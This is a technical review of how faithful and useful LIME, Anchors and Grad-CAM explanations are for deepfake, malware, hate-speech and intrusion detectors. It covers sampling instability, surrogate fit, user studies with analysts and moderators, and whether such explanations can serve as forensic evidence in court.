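Biswas tested Grad-CAM on fakes from 20 generators, using detectors trained on face swaps. The test divides each picture into 64 squares, removes them one at a time, and checks whether removing the squares that Grad-CAM ranks highest changes the detector's score most. For each generator, Biswas also measured how well the detector separated fake pictures from genuine ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The main detector scored 0.95 on simswap, a face-swapping program, and 0.43 on pixart, which generates whole faces.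 Grad-CAM's explanations were more faithful on generators where the detector did better, with a correlation of 0.94.

Biswas first used an ordinary deletion test, which ranked the generators in the opposite order. A good detector gives fakes scores very close to 1, which distorts any comparison based on the size of the drop in score. The later test avoids this by comparing only ranks, but it still removes squares, so it may suffer from the problem that Gowrisankar and Thing described.

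The result may not carry over to LIME. Grad-CAM infers importance from the network's gradients, while LIME directly measures how the detector's output changes when patches are removed, so it might describe even a poor detector correctly. But a faithful explanation of a poor detector's guess doesn't help an examiner decide whether a picture is genuine, and the explanation looks the same on the screen whether or not the detector was trained on images from that generator.

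### Cues spread over the whole image

Ribeiro and colleagues used sepia-toned photographs to illustrate a limitation of LIME that also applies to detectors that react to a pattern running through the whole picture. Two hypothetical detectors show what LIME would do with a detector of this kind.

Suppose an image generator leaves a faint regular pattern across the whole picture, and the detector's score is the share of the picture that has this pattern. If the picture is divided into 50 equal patches, blanking out any one lowers the score by 0.02. LIME's linear model would fit this detector perfectly and give every patch a weight of 0.02. The software would still highlight five patches, its default number, and tiny errors would determine which five. An examiner would see five outlined areas and conclude that the evidence was in those areas.

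Suppose the detector gives a score of 1 whenever at least a fifth of the picture carries the pattern. LIME keeps each patch with probability one half, so a copy has about 25 of its 50 patches left and almost never fewer than 10. Almost every copy would score 1, and all the weights would be zero, although the pattern is the only reason for the verdict.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring how well the linear model matches the classifier on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. This guards well against interactions between features, but it wouldn't help here because the linear model fits both detectors perfectly. Showing all 50 weights would help more. If they are nearly equal, or all close to zero, the examiner has a reason to distrust the outlines.

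The problem is the choice of features, not the fitting. The features could be bands of detail, from broad areas of light and dark to the finest texture, instead of patches. LIME could then remove one band at a time from the whole picture to show which band the score depended on. The sepia model would be easy to explain if colour tone were a feature.

### An example with frequency patterns

Some detectors look for such patterns explicitly. *An Explainable FFT-Based Spatial-Frequency Fusion Framework for Deepfake Detection* (Kirui, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector with two branches. One examines the picture itself, and the other examines its spectrum, which the fast Fourier transform (FFT) calculates by breaking the picture down into regular waves, from slow changes in brightness to fine detail. The strength of each wave depends on every pixel, so blanking out one patch changes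 the whole spectrum, and no part of the spectrum belongs to a particular patch.

Kirui and colleagues used Grad-CAM and LIME to check whether their detector relies on traces of manipulation rather than shortcuts such as compression. They show results for four pairs of genuine and fake faces. Both methods mostly highlight the eyes, nose, mouth and edges of the face, and the researchers conclude that this supports their design.

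The pictures are weak support, since Kirui and colleagues did not test whether the highlighted areas drive the score. The detector receives close crops of faces, so eyes, noses, mouths and edges make up much of what there is to highlight. Grad-CAM covers only the image branch, so it cannot show what the spectrum contributed. LIME takes both branches into account, because blanking out a patch also changes the spectrum, but it can express their combined effect only as weights for patches.

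How much this matters depends on how far the detector relies on the spectrum. In the researchers' own comparison on Celeb-DF, the branch that examines the picture was 99.2% accurate alone, the spectrum branch 62.2%, and the full detector 99.6%. For most pictures the spectrum was probably not needed, so LIME's patches could be a fair description. But adding the spectrum cut the errors by about half, from 0.83% to 0.39%. A map of the face would be most misleading for the verdicts that the spectrum changed, and none of the examples is identified as one of them.

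A shortcut could also produce the same highlights. Kirui and colleagues divided about 101,000 face pictures from Celeb-DF into five groups, training on some and testing on another. They do not say whether all the frames of one video went into the same group. If they didn't, the detector could do well by recognising faces it had seen in training, which would also involve the eyes, nose and mouth. Splitting the data by video, or better by person, would settle this.

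### Anchors on manipulated faces

*Explainable deepfake detection across different modalities* (Momin, Sufian and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 papers and lists only one detector of fake pictures or videos that uses Anchors. Most of the picture detectors in its table use Grad-CAM. LIME appears only twice, both times for video.

The only Anchors study is Jayakumar and Skandhakumar (2022), *A visually interpretable forensic deepfake detection tool using anchors*. Their tool is for investigators who may have to testify in court that a video is fake. Its detector, based on an earlier version of EfficientNet, was 91.9% accurate. They judged the explanations from Anchors easier to interpret than LIME's, which is a finding about plausibility. They also report an "anchor affinity score" of 70.23%, which is not one of the usual measures of faithfulness. None of the attack tests of 2023, 2024 and 2025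 included Anchors.

Momin and colleagues suggest that an anchor for a picture might be a rule that certain facial asymmetries indicate a fake. The standard Anchors method can't produce such a rule, because its conditions are patches of one particular picture. It can only show that the detector will keep classifying that picture as fake as long as those patches stay the same. Such a rule has no obvious meaning for another face, so an examiner loses the main advantage of Anchors over LIME, which is knowing where else the explanation applies.

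Ribeiro and colleagues test a rule on composite pictures, which are themselves manipulated. A better forgery detector will flag these composites more reliably, so we will learn less about the original picture from the resulting rule.

Filling the patches with their average colour, as Alibi can, doesn't remove the difficulty. The results of Gowrisankar and Thing suggest that the choice of filling could largely determine the rule. XceptionNet rated DeepFakes pictures as more likely to be fake when part of the face was missing, so nearly every copy with flat patches might keep the label "fake", and Anchors would return an empty rule. But the same detector classified completely blurred fakes as genuine, so if the patches were heavily blurred instead, the rule might have to include much of the face. The same picture and detector could yield two very different explanations, each with a precision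 above 0.95 on its own copies.

The noisy faces from the 2025 study, which the detector accepts as genuine, would allow a proper test of Anchors. Anchors could keep some patches of the fake, fill the rest from the noisy version, and look for the smallest set of kept patches that keeps the verdict at "fake". When the original video is known, the fill could come from that instead. Nobody seems to have published either experiment.

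## Why do the explanations sometimes misdescribe the classifier?

An explanation from LIME or Anchors can be wrong because the altered copies of the input are too few or badly chosen, or because a short list of weights or a single rule is too simple to describe the classifier's answers. LIME has little trouble with simple classifiers. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that when a text classifier adds up one contribution per word and all copies count equally, LIME gives each word a weight of roughly 1.36 times its contribution. LIME therefore ranks the words correctly, but detection models are rarely that simple.

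### Too few copies

LIME randomly alters copies of an input, so two runs on the same input can return different features. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one decision of a random forest trained on breast cancer data. Each run used 1,000 copies and listed five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied.

Much of this happens because some features are nearly tied. Lasso adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that best accounts for what the earlier ones left unexplained. If two features are nearly tied, the random copies determine which enters first, and that choice affects all the later ones.

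The number of copies needed also rises steeply with the number of features. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's weights for a text settle on fixed values as the copies increase, but the number of copies their guarantee requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the words multiplies it by about 500. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui found growth with the seventh power of the number of patches. These are worst-case guarantees, and at the default kernel width they require impractically many copies. In practice, LIME needs far fewer. On a Yelp review with 35 distinct words and a simple rule-based classifier, 100 runs with the default 5,000 copies gave weights close to the predicted ones. A short comment is therefore a fairly easy case. LIME had almost no chance of giving reliable weights for the Android detector DAMD, where Warnecke and colleagues used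 500 copies to explain up to half a million instructions.

Sampling can also distort Anchors explanations. The official code estimates a rule's precision from samples, so a moderator may see a word in the rule that had no effect on the decision. Lopardo and colleagues proved that an idealised version, which checks every possible rule and knows each rule's exact precision, never includes a word that the classifier ignores.

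### Copies from too wide a neighbourhood

Testing more altered copies of the input won't help if they come from the wrong region. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) distinguished three sources of uncertainty in LIME: random sampling, the choice of settings, and differences between inputs in how credible the explanations make the model look.

To study the settings, they built a dataset with eight features. A decision tree split the inputs into six groups using three of the features, and within each group a set of three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on these data and ran LIME 100 times on one input from each group. In several groups LIME mostly listed the features that separate the groups, and missed those that mattered within the group. For one of these inputs the researchers then drew the copies from a region a tenth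 as wide, and LIME picked out the right three features. With boosted trees in place of the forest, the narrower region helped too, but one of the separating features stayed on the list. (The labelling rule as printed seems to give every input the same label, so the data must have differed somewhat from the description.)

LIME's first explanations were misleading, though not exactly false. They described a wider region than a reader would assume, because many of the copies had landed in other groups, where different features mattered. Narrowing the region is easy for a number such as a file's size. It is harder for words and permissions, which are either present or absent, because even the closest copy is missing a whole word or permission.

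Zhang and colleagues illustrated their third source of uncertainty with a classifier they trained to separate newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography. For one post, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in repeated runs, while for another it selected uninformative words. The researchers took this as a reason to doubt the explanations, but the classifier may have relied on uninformative words for the second post, as Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier did with message headers.

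Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found that two runs of LIME on the same picture had an overlap below 0.4, where 1 means identical explanations, even with 16,384 partly blanked copies of the picture. They attribute this to how LIME weights each copy by its closeness to the original. With 20 patches and a kernel width of 0.25, a copy with half its patches blanked gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and a copy with one blanked gets about 10⁻⁷. Only about two copies in 100,000 have at most one patch blanked. The regression therefore has almost nothing to fit, and its penalty on large coefficients pushes them all towards zero.

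That calculation measures distance by the number of missing patches. The LIME package uses cosine distance for images by default, which gives half-blanked copies far larger weights. Tiny weights are therefore a risk for people who combine the default width with another distance, but they can't explain unstable results from the package's default settings. The likelier cause of those is that 1,000 copies are too few for 50 or 100 patches.

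### A poor fit that the user never sees

LIME shows the weights of its linear model but usually not how closely that model reproduces the classifier's score. In *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2019) checked this for an example in LIME's online tutorial, a random forest that sorts iris flowers into species. In about 20% of the explanations, the linear model's score differed from the forest's probability by more than 0.4, even though the iris data have only four features.

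Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, use local concordance to measure how closely an explanation matches the classifier on the input itself. It is 1 minus the gap between their two scores. LIME's three-word explanation of "you absolute idiot" has a concordance of 0.90, and the version that keeps only "idiot" has a concordance of 0.80. In one of the paper's examples, a random forest gave a probability of 0.72 that a person often consumed caffeine. LIME's explanations, limited to four features, had an average concordance of 0.78, so they missed the forest's probability by 0.22 on average. A linear model that underestimated it by that much would give 0.50, which no longer supports the forest's label. On the same data, LIME's concordance stayed low for neural networks, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers even when the explanations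 could use more features.

A common measure of overall fit is R², the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the linear model accounts for. A linear model can have a high R² and still be seriously wrong about one feature. If all copies count equally, LIME's explanation of the toy comment has an R² of 0.92, yet it gives "you" a weight of 0.20 even though removing the word lowers the score by 0.40.

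White and d'Avila Garcez also warn that R² can mislead people who want to know what would reverse a decision. Their method, CLEAR, finds the smallest change to each feature that flips the classifier's label and compares it with the change that a local regression predicts. For one patient whom a model predicted to have diabetes, the regression implied that lowering glucose by 0.96 on a standardised scale would flip the prediction, but the reduction actually needed was 1.32. Across five datasets, CLEAR was on average over 40% more faithful than LIME. However, the comparison favours CLEAR because it measures the same kind of error that CLEAR is designed to reduce.

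### Copies unlike the training data

A classifier's answer to a copy reveals little if the copy is unlike anything the classifier was trained on. Amparore and colleagues warn that LIME's copies may fall outside the range of real examples, where the classifier can behave unreliably. Lopardo and colleagues raise the same concern about Anchors' default placeholder, which turns a review into a meaningless string. The problem is probably worst for images, since LIME typically blanks about half of a picture, far more than He and colleagues removed in their tests.

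LIME's explanation also depends on the reference, the black, blurred or averaged version that replaces a patch. Tan and colleagues point out that LIME samples only combinations of the original picture and this reference. Suppose that darkening a patch lowers a detector's score and brightening it raises the score. The patch then gets a positive weight with a black reference and a negative weight with a white one. Both weights are correct for their own comparison, but an examiner who sees only a coloured patch does not know which reference LIME used.

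Such errors are systematic, so sampling more perturbed copies of the input reproduces them more precisely. An analyst who runs LIME twice and gets the same explanation has ruled out sampling noise but not systematic error.

### Features that share or swap credit

LIME's weights can mislead when one feature can substitute for another. Suppose a malware detector gives an app a score of 0.9 if it has either permission to read the phone's state or a call that reads the subscriber's identity, and 0.1 if it has neither. For an app with both, if each feature has an even chance of staying in each altered copy, LIME gives each a weight of 0.4. An analyst might expect removing the permission to lower the score by 0.4, but the call alone would keep it at 0.9.

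Anchors needs only one of the two features. Both one-condition rules have a precision of 1 and the same coverage, so which one Anchors returns depends on chance and may change between runs. LIME behaves similarly if the user asks for a single feature. Drawing more copies cannot break a real tie, so S-LIME limits how many it draws.

Correlated features also affect the detector itself. If the permission and the call nearly always occur together in the training data, training may put the weight on either one or split it between them. A change in the explanation after retraining may therefore come from a change in the detector rather than an error in LIME.

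Lopardo and colleagues found that swapping is more common when the classifier is confident, both for neural networks and for the linear review classifier. They compared the anchors for three networks with the words that most affected each network's output, judging by its gradients. The average overlap was 0.45 to 0.76 for all positive reviews and 0.52 to 0.88 for those where the network's confidence was below 0.85.

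### Two explanations of the same known rule

When LIME and Anchors disagree about a real detector, it is hard to tell which is right. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, avoided this problem by explaining classifiers whose logic they had written themselves or could read directly. The classifiers labelled reviews as positive, and they ran each method 100 times on a review.

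| What makes a review positive | Words with weight in LIME | Anchors' rule |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | "good" | "good" |
| "good", or both "not" and "bad" | "good" most, then "not" and "bad" equally | "good" |
| both "very" and "good" ("very" occurs four times) | both equally | usually both |
| both "very" and "good" ("very" occurs five times) | both equally | usually only "good" |
| a weighted sum: +5 for "good", -1 for "love" | both | "good" |

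In the second row, LIME and Anchors give different words for the same decision, and both are right. "Good" is enough for a positive label, so the shortest rule contains only that word. LIME includes "not" and "bad" because they keep the label positive in copies without "good". If every word had an even chance of being kept and all copies counted equally, "good" would get a weight of 0.75 and the other two 0.25 each. A moderator reading the anchor would not learn that deleting "good" leaves the label unchanged.

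In the last row, "love" counts against the positive label, and an anchor cannot show words that count against a label. The anchor for a comment flagged as toxic would likewise omit the words that made the comment seem milder.

Repetition is harder to defend, because a fifth "very" changes Anchors' rule but not the classifier's decision. LIME is unaffected.

Another of their classifiers accepts either "not" and "bad" or "very" and "good". If each word appears once, the two pairs are equally good anchors. A rule requiring only "good" has a precision of 0.63, because it fails whenever a copy loses "very" and at least one of "not" and "bad". If "very" appears four times, that precision rises to 0.95, just high enough that Anchors can return "good" alone. A spammer or an angry commenter who repeats a word could unintentionally change the explanation in the same way.

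Lopardo and Garreau also tested logistic regression models, which have a known weight for every word. They compared the words in each anchor with the same number of the model's most important words. The average overlap was 0.67 for restaurant reviews, 0.29 for Yelp and 0.22 for film reviews. LIME did better and ran faster. On the film reviews, Anchors took 34 seconds on average, and the time varied very widely.

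Lopardo and Garreau acknowledge that the overlap score favors LIME, because an anchor only has to be sufficient for the prediction. Their results still give moderators a reason to prefer LIME when they want to know everything that influenced a decision, and not to take a word's absence from an anchor as evidence that it was irrelevant.

### What the repairs fix

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys nearly 50 variants of LIME and sorts them by the problem they address: copies that are not local enough, a poor fit, output that is hard to interpret, instability, or slowness. Half have no public code. Most papers compare a new variant only with standard LIME, so there is little evidence about which is best.

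The survey's specialised application areas, of which healthcare is the most common, do not include content moderation, malware analysis or image forensics. Researchers may have tested a general-purpose variant on a detector, but the survey records no such test.

Using more perturbed copies of the input reduces sampling noise, and S-LIME calculates how many to use. Each time it chooses a feature, it tests whether the top-ranked candidate would probably still rank first in a fresh sample. If not, it estimates how many copies it needs and starts again. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so if the candidate's lead over the runner-up is half as large as the test requires, S-LIME needs four times as many copies. This is practical for a detector on the analyst's own computer but may be impossible for a remote service with a request limit.

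DLIME, a variant of LIME, replaces random sampling with real training examples similar to the input, so it gives the same answer every time. *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that DLIME's approximation of the classifier may be bad where there are few training examples. This is likely to be true of unusual malware, which analysts most want explained. DLIME also needs the training data, which outsiders seldom have.

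OptiLIME chooses the kernel width automatically, balancing stability against fit. Tan and colleagues instead draw copies that are already close to the original and count them all equally. In theory this gives the same weights as LIME with far fewer copies, but the user still has to choose a sensible width. At a width of 1, their formula keeps each patch with a probability of 73%. At 0.25, it would remove a given patch only about once in nine million copies, so practically every copy would be identical to the original picture. Another version adds random noise around the input and needs no reference. That could cause new problems for a manipulation detector, since noise alone can change its verdict.

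Replacing LIME's linear surrogate with a more flexible model can greatly improve the fit. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), a linear surrogate scored 0.297 for fidelity on California house prices, and a tree-like neural model scored 0.960. The linear surrogate was nearly perfectly stable across the benchmark, which the paper attributes partly to its inflexibility. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also reports significantly smaller errors than LIME's with a non-linear surrogate, but explanations from such surrogates are harder to read than a list of weights.

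LORE, which Knab and colleagues count as a variant of LIME, and LEMNA replace LIME's single linear model with more flexible surrogates, but both were less stable than LIME in Fan and colleagues' tests on Android malware. Fitting a more flexible surrogate involves more estimates from the same perturbed copies of the input, so it may need many more copies.

Researchers have tried to improve explanations of detectors by using more realistic copies of the input. LIME-LLM uses fluent rewrites of hateful posts, and Tsigos and colleagues use adversarially altered faces. Both studies report gains, although neither test was fully independent of the method. Each method needs another model or a search procedure to produce the copies.

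Reporting how well an explanation fits the classifier is the safeguard that needs the least computation, though it doesn't improve the explanation. LIME has already scored every altered copy of the input, so calculating R² and local concordance requires no further queries. Amparore and colleagues recommend that explanations always come with such measures. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, reports the average R² over all test cases and repeats each explanation ten times to measure stability. Averages are useful for choosing a method, but not enough for someone handling a single alert. In that study, a neural network's explanations were less stable for buildings near the boundary between two types, which an overall average would obscure.

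For a single alert, the analyst needs the classifier's score next to the LIME surrogate's score, the surrogate's R² for that input, and the features that LIME lists again when rerun. Anchors reports its precision, but measures it only on altered copies of the input that it generates, and two precise anchors can still conflict. Someone can deliberately build a model whose perturbation-based explanations look innocent, so these figures are weaker evidence when the analyst has reason to distrust the detector's supplier.

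## Do the explanations help investigators, and can they serve as evidence?

Students in a 2018 experiment predicted a model's behaviour more reliably with anchors than with LIME. Studies of security analysts and moderators at work are less encouraging, and none of those described below tested Anchors. Forensic researchers have proposed ways to use LIME in investigations, but they have hardly tested whether its explanations are accurate.

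### The Anchors user study

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Each student worked with two models, one predicting people's income and the other predicting reoffending, and used LIME for one and Anchors for the other. For each model, the student looked at ten decisions and then predicted what the model would decide in ten new cases. The student predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second. In the last part, a model answered questions about two photographs, and the students predicted its answers to 20 questions before and after seeing an explanation.

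The researchers told the students to answer only if they were very confident and to choose "I don't know" otherwise. The table shows how often they answered and how often their answers were right, with no explanation and with one.

| Task | Right, no explanation | Right, LIME | Right, Anchors | Answered, no explanation | Answered, LIME | Answered, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100.0% | 79.6% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
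| Reoffending | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 63.5% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| First photograph | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% | 39.8% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Second photograph | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% | 30.8% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

LIME did the most harm on the first photograph, where students who saw its explanation answered almost twice as often as they had without one but were right slightly less often. Students took 4 to 14 seconds per prediction with anchors and 9 to 29 seconds with LIME, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors.

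Students who used Anchors had high precision but left many cases unanswered. On the income task, students with LIME were right about roughly 61% of all cases and wrong about 28%, while students with Anchors were right about 43% and made no errors. On the reoffending task, students with LIME gave about twice as many correct answers as students with Anchors, and both groups made hardly any errors. Which method is better depends on whether a wrong prediction is worse than no prediction.

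The results changed again when students saw two explanations. On the income task, students with two anchors were right 87.4% of the time, slightly less than those with two LIME explanations (89.9%). On the reoffending task, students with anchors were right 95.8% of the time, compared with 72.9% for LIME. If the groups were equal in size, each figure comes from only 13 students and about 130 cases, so small differences mean little.

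The study provides little evidence about trained examiners. Its student participants understood models and predictions, which many investigators may not, but they had no special knowledge of the cases. They had to predict the model's output, which an analyst can find out by running the detector. They did not have to judge whether the model was right, which is what an analyst needs to know about the file at hand. The hate-speech study by Böck and colleagues had the same limitation. The anchors were also short, with one to five conditions, whereas Anchors' rules for Android malware families averaged 14.3 conditions in one of Fan and colleagues' datasets.

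### Security analysts

*Towards XAI in the SOC* (Eriksson and Grov, 2022) reports interviews with ten people who worked in or supported a security operations centre. Each saw two alerts about a simple network scan. One came from a hand-written rule that triggers when a single address sends more than 50 packets of a certain kind within a second. The other came from a neural network, and the interviewees saw it in three versions, one without an explanation, one with LIME and one with SHAP. The explanations listed the three most important features, alongside a summary of the training data and a short text on why the features might matter.

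The interviewees found the rule's alert easy to understand, probably because most of them were used to such alerts. LIME and SHAP drew their attention to features they had not considered, and one interviewee said starting with the most important features sped up the work. As a group, however, they saw no time advantage in either kind of alert. They thought the neural network's alerts required more knowledge and did not explain enough to base a decision on. Many also wanted to understand the model as a whole, which local explanations cannot provide.

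Unfamiliar features are not always useful. SHAP's top three included a "time to live" of 254, a counter that the sending machine sets on each packet. The network was trained on UNSW-NB15, traffic that researchers generated in a laboratory, so this value could be an artefact of the equipment that produced the attacks. The interviews compared the alerts with each other, so they could not show whether an analyst would recognise such an artefact.

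*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) reports a live trial that added explanations to the tools eleven analysts used every day. The analysts were checking files assessed by a malware classifier, and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, listed the features that made each file look malicious or benign. The researchers logged the analysts' clicks and compared their decisions before and after the change. The analysts made little use of the explanations, and their decisions did not become more accurate. A survey of their trust in the tool largely failed because filling it in interrupted their work.

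The location of the explanations may account for much of this. The analysts made their decisions in an incident-tracking system that showed the classifier's verdict, but the explanations were in a separate scanning application. The analysts may also have seldom questioned the verdict. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the explanations were good, but analysts would probably have ignored a list from LIME in the same place.

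In *More Questions than Answers?* (2024), Suh, Li and colleagues built LIME and SHAP into a tool for cyber analysts at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The model decided whether a Python file contained machine-learning code, and the tool highlighted the words that counted for or against that decision. The researchers had hoped that two methods would be more robust than one, but SHAP sometimes marked words as strong support that LIME marked as strong evidence against, which confused users. Some analysts, once they understood that the explanation was separate from the model, expected it to correct the model's mistakes by itself.

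One user asked whether the model should rely on words like "def" and "print", which appear in many Python files regardless of what the code does. That question would be useful to a developer, but these are impressions from demonstrations, and the researchers had not yet carried out a formal evaluation.

Analysts can also misread a LIME explanation that contains no obvious mistake. *SoK* describes a test in which LIME gave very low weights to all the features of almost every network record. An analyst might conclude that similar records would get the same label. *SoK* interprets the low weights as a sign that LIME had little confidence in the prediction, but LIME does not report a confidence. Weights can be low because the detector's score hardly changes near the input, or because the linear model fits badly. To tell which, the analyst would need to see how well the linear model fits and the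 range of the detector's scores for the altered copies of the record.

Most of this research involves few people. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) lists earlier studies of AI tools in security operations centres. The sample sizes it gives range from 6 to 21 practitioners, and it adds 25 interviews of its own. Few of these people do forensic work. Of the 18 people interviewed for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023), eight did reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its code) and three examined individual computers for evidence.

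*Too Much to Trust?* (2025) draws on a survey of 248 security professionals and 24 interviews. It examines the practical limits of methods such as LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, and models how an explanation's complexity and timing affect people's trust in it. But people can trust an explanation and find it useful without making better decisions. Only the Sandia trial by Nyre-Yu and colleagues measured decisions during live work.

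According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), the most persistent barriers are poor integration with analysts' tools, explanations that do not match the concepts analysts use, and delays during live investigations. The survey suggests that language models could turn feature weights into ordinary language. It cites a system whose explanations analysts judged more accurate and useful than a language model's unaided output. However, analysts' ratings measure plausibility, so a fluent explanation could be rated highly even if the weights it describes are wrong.

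The same caution applies to checking explanations against expert knowledge. In *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and Vaarandi (2025) compared four explanation methods, including LIME, on real alerts from a university's security operations centre. They worked with the centre's analysts to identify the features that matter for classifying alerts.

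### Moderators and image examiners

The best experiment with professionals comes from content moderation. Calabrese and colleagues had 25 Snapchat moderators each judge 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three conditions. In one condition the moderators saw only the post, and in another they also saw the policy rule it supposedly broke. In the third, coloured tags marked parts of the post and labelled each part's role, such as the target of the abuse or a dehumanising comparison.

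The policy rule had no effect on speed. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, without any significant change in accuracy. With tags, 36% of the moderators became significantly faster, 52% showed no significant change and 12% became slower. All the slower ones had seen the tags in their first batch, when they were still getting used to the task. Most moderators (84%) preferred the tags, and 60% used them consistently, compared with 8% for the policy rule.

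Human annotators, not LIME, wrote the tags, because the best available model for producing them had an F1 score of only about 53%. LIME also highlights words, but it does not identify which is the target and which is the insult, so it might help moderators less. In each condition, 10% of the posts broke the policy but came with a wrong explanation, and the moderators' accuracy on these did not change significantly. That is reassuring about experienced moderators, but less experienced people may be easier to mislead. Calabrese and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with paid online workers in which wrong explanations risked changing people's minds.

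For manipulated images, *ProtoExplorer* (2023) reports how five video experts at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, all with more than nine years' experience there, tried a detector that explains its verdict by comparing parts of a video with prototypes. The experts already used automatic deepfake detectors but relied heavily on inspecting the video themselves. The researchers used the sessions and interviews to improve the tool. They did not compare it directly with the experts' existing tools or test LIME or Anchors, so the study mainly shows how such experts combine a detector's output with their own examination.

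### LIME in digital investigations

Khalid, Iqbal and Fung (2024), in *Towards a unified XAI-based framework for digital forensic investigations*, propose XAI-DF, a workflow with three stages: collecting the evidence, running an AI model on it, and explaining the model's predictions. A human checks the results at every stage. They demonstrate it on computer memory and network traffic.

For the memory example, the researchers infected virtual Windows machines with malware and captured their memory and that of some clean machines. They extracted 55 features of each running process and trained classifiers to identify malicious ones, which they did with 91% to 95% accuracy. They then used LIME to explain how a decision tree classified one randomly chosen process. LIME gave the largest weights to a count of redirected system calls and the number of threads, which are plausible signs of malware.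 The process's ID number also contributed.

SHAP's ranking for the whole dataset put the process's ID and its parent's ID among the top features. Windows assigns these numbers when processes start, so they should not reveal whether a process is malicious. The features came from only 20 memory captures from Windows 7 and 10, so the model may have learned to recognise particular machines or sessions. Khalid and colleagues list these features but don't discuss this possibility, although the LIME and SHAP results gave reason to suspect it.

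The network example used the same laboratory traffic as Eriksson and Grov. A decision tree separated normal traffic from attacks with 98.4% accuracy and identified the type of traffic with 85.1% accuracy. LIME explained one random record. The researchers did not test whether the explanation was faithful or whether a second run would give the same result, and the paper does not give the seed, the number of copies or the fit. Faithfulness is easy to check with a decision tree, because anyone can read the conditions that led to its answer. The framework recommends comparing LIME's output with an explanation taken directly from the model, but the demonstrations don't include this step.

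Khalid and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hall and colleagues (2022) that gives stronger support for LIME. Hall and colleagues prepared 23 disk images and marked the target pictures and videos with a hidden code for their classifier to find. Because they had planted the code, they knew which feature the classifier should use, and LIME showed that it was relying on others. An investigator could use LIME in the same way to reject a faulty tool before applying the tool to evidence.

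Alam and Altiparmak reviewed 69 articles in a survey published in its final form in 2026, and proposed a five-layer framework covering the whole forensic process. They ran no experiment and left the details for future work. They warn that a surrogate model can make the same predictions as the original for different reasons, which could lead an analyst to a different conclusion about the evidence.

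*SIFT* (Alam and Demir, 2024) uses LIME to select the inputs to a neural network for file carving, the recovery of files from a damaged or erased disk. The disk's index is missing, so the examiner has to work out each fragment's file type from its raw bytes. Alam and Demir took 47,482 fragments of 20 file types, ran LIME on a sample of 1,200, and removed the byte values to which it gave little weight. They then trained the network on the remaining ones.

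The paper reports an accuracy of 82.37% with LIME, but its counts (7,857 correct out of 9,497) give 82.73%. The accuracy without LIME or SHAP was 79.77%, but that was with a random forest, while the LIME result came from a neural network. In the only comparison that kept the model the same, a random forest improved from 79.7% to 79.9% with features selected using SHAP. There was no such comparison for LIME, so the change of model may account for most of the gain.

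The test may also be too easy. The fragments came from only seven files of each type, and the researchers divided the fragments, not the files, into training and test sets, so the network could have learned to recognise particular files. This doesn't directly affect the examiner's view of a case, because *SIFT* doesn't explain individual results. Its accuracy shows that LIME picked usable features, but not that LIME's weights would reliably explain why the tool classified a particular fragment as a PDF.

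### What courts ask of a technique

Alam and Altiparmak say that forensic evidence must be relevant and must come from appropriately validated scientific methods. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, US federal judges may consider whether anyone has tested the technique, its known or potential error rate, and the standards that control its use. The high-risk category in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes AI systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. Among other things, these systems must have automatic logging and be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. The Act does not prescribe LIME or any other explanation method.

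LIME might show that a detector responded to the mouth in a video. This describes the detector's behavior, and it is relevant to whether someone altered the mouth only if the detector has proved reliable on similar videos.

Scamardo argues in the master's thesis *AI Forensics* (2025/26) that investigators should treat AI systems as forensic objects, with logged experiments, integrity checks and a documented chain of custody. If an examiner records the random seed, another examiner with the same software and detector can reproduce a LIME or Anchors explanation. But a different seed may produce a different explanation, and an opposing expert would probably try one. The examiner should therefore run the method with many seeds and report how often each feature appears in the explanations.

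The detector may also have changed or disappeared. Once the Perspective API has closed, nobody will be able to rerun an explanation of one of its scores unless they have kept the altered comments and their scores. LIME fits its linear model using only those scores and the rows of ones and zeros that represent the altered comments. If an examiner saves both, the defence can try another kernel width or a longer list of features without access to the detector. This is harder with Anchors, because each step of its search depends on new predictions from the detector.

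Neither method has a known error rate that applies across detectors. In earlier tests, LIME's faithfulness and stability varied widely between the malware and image detectors. Anchors reports a precision, but this is measured only on altered copies of the input, and a court could easily mistake it for the probability that the detector's verdict is correct.

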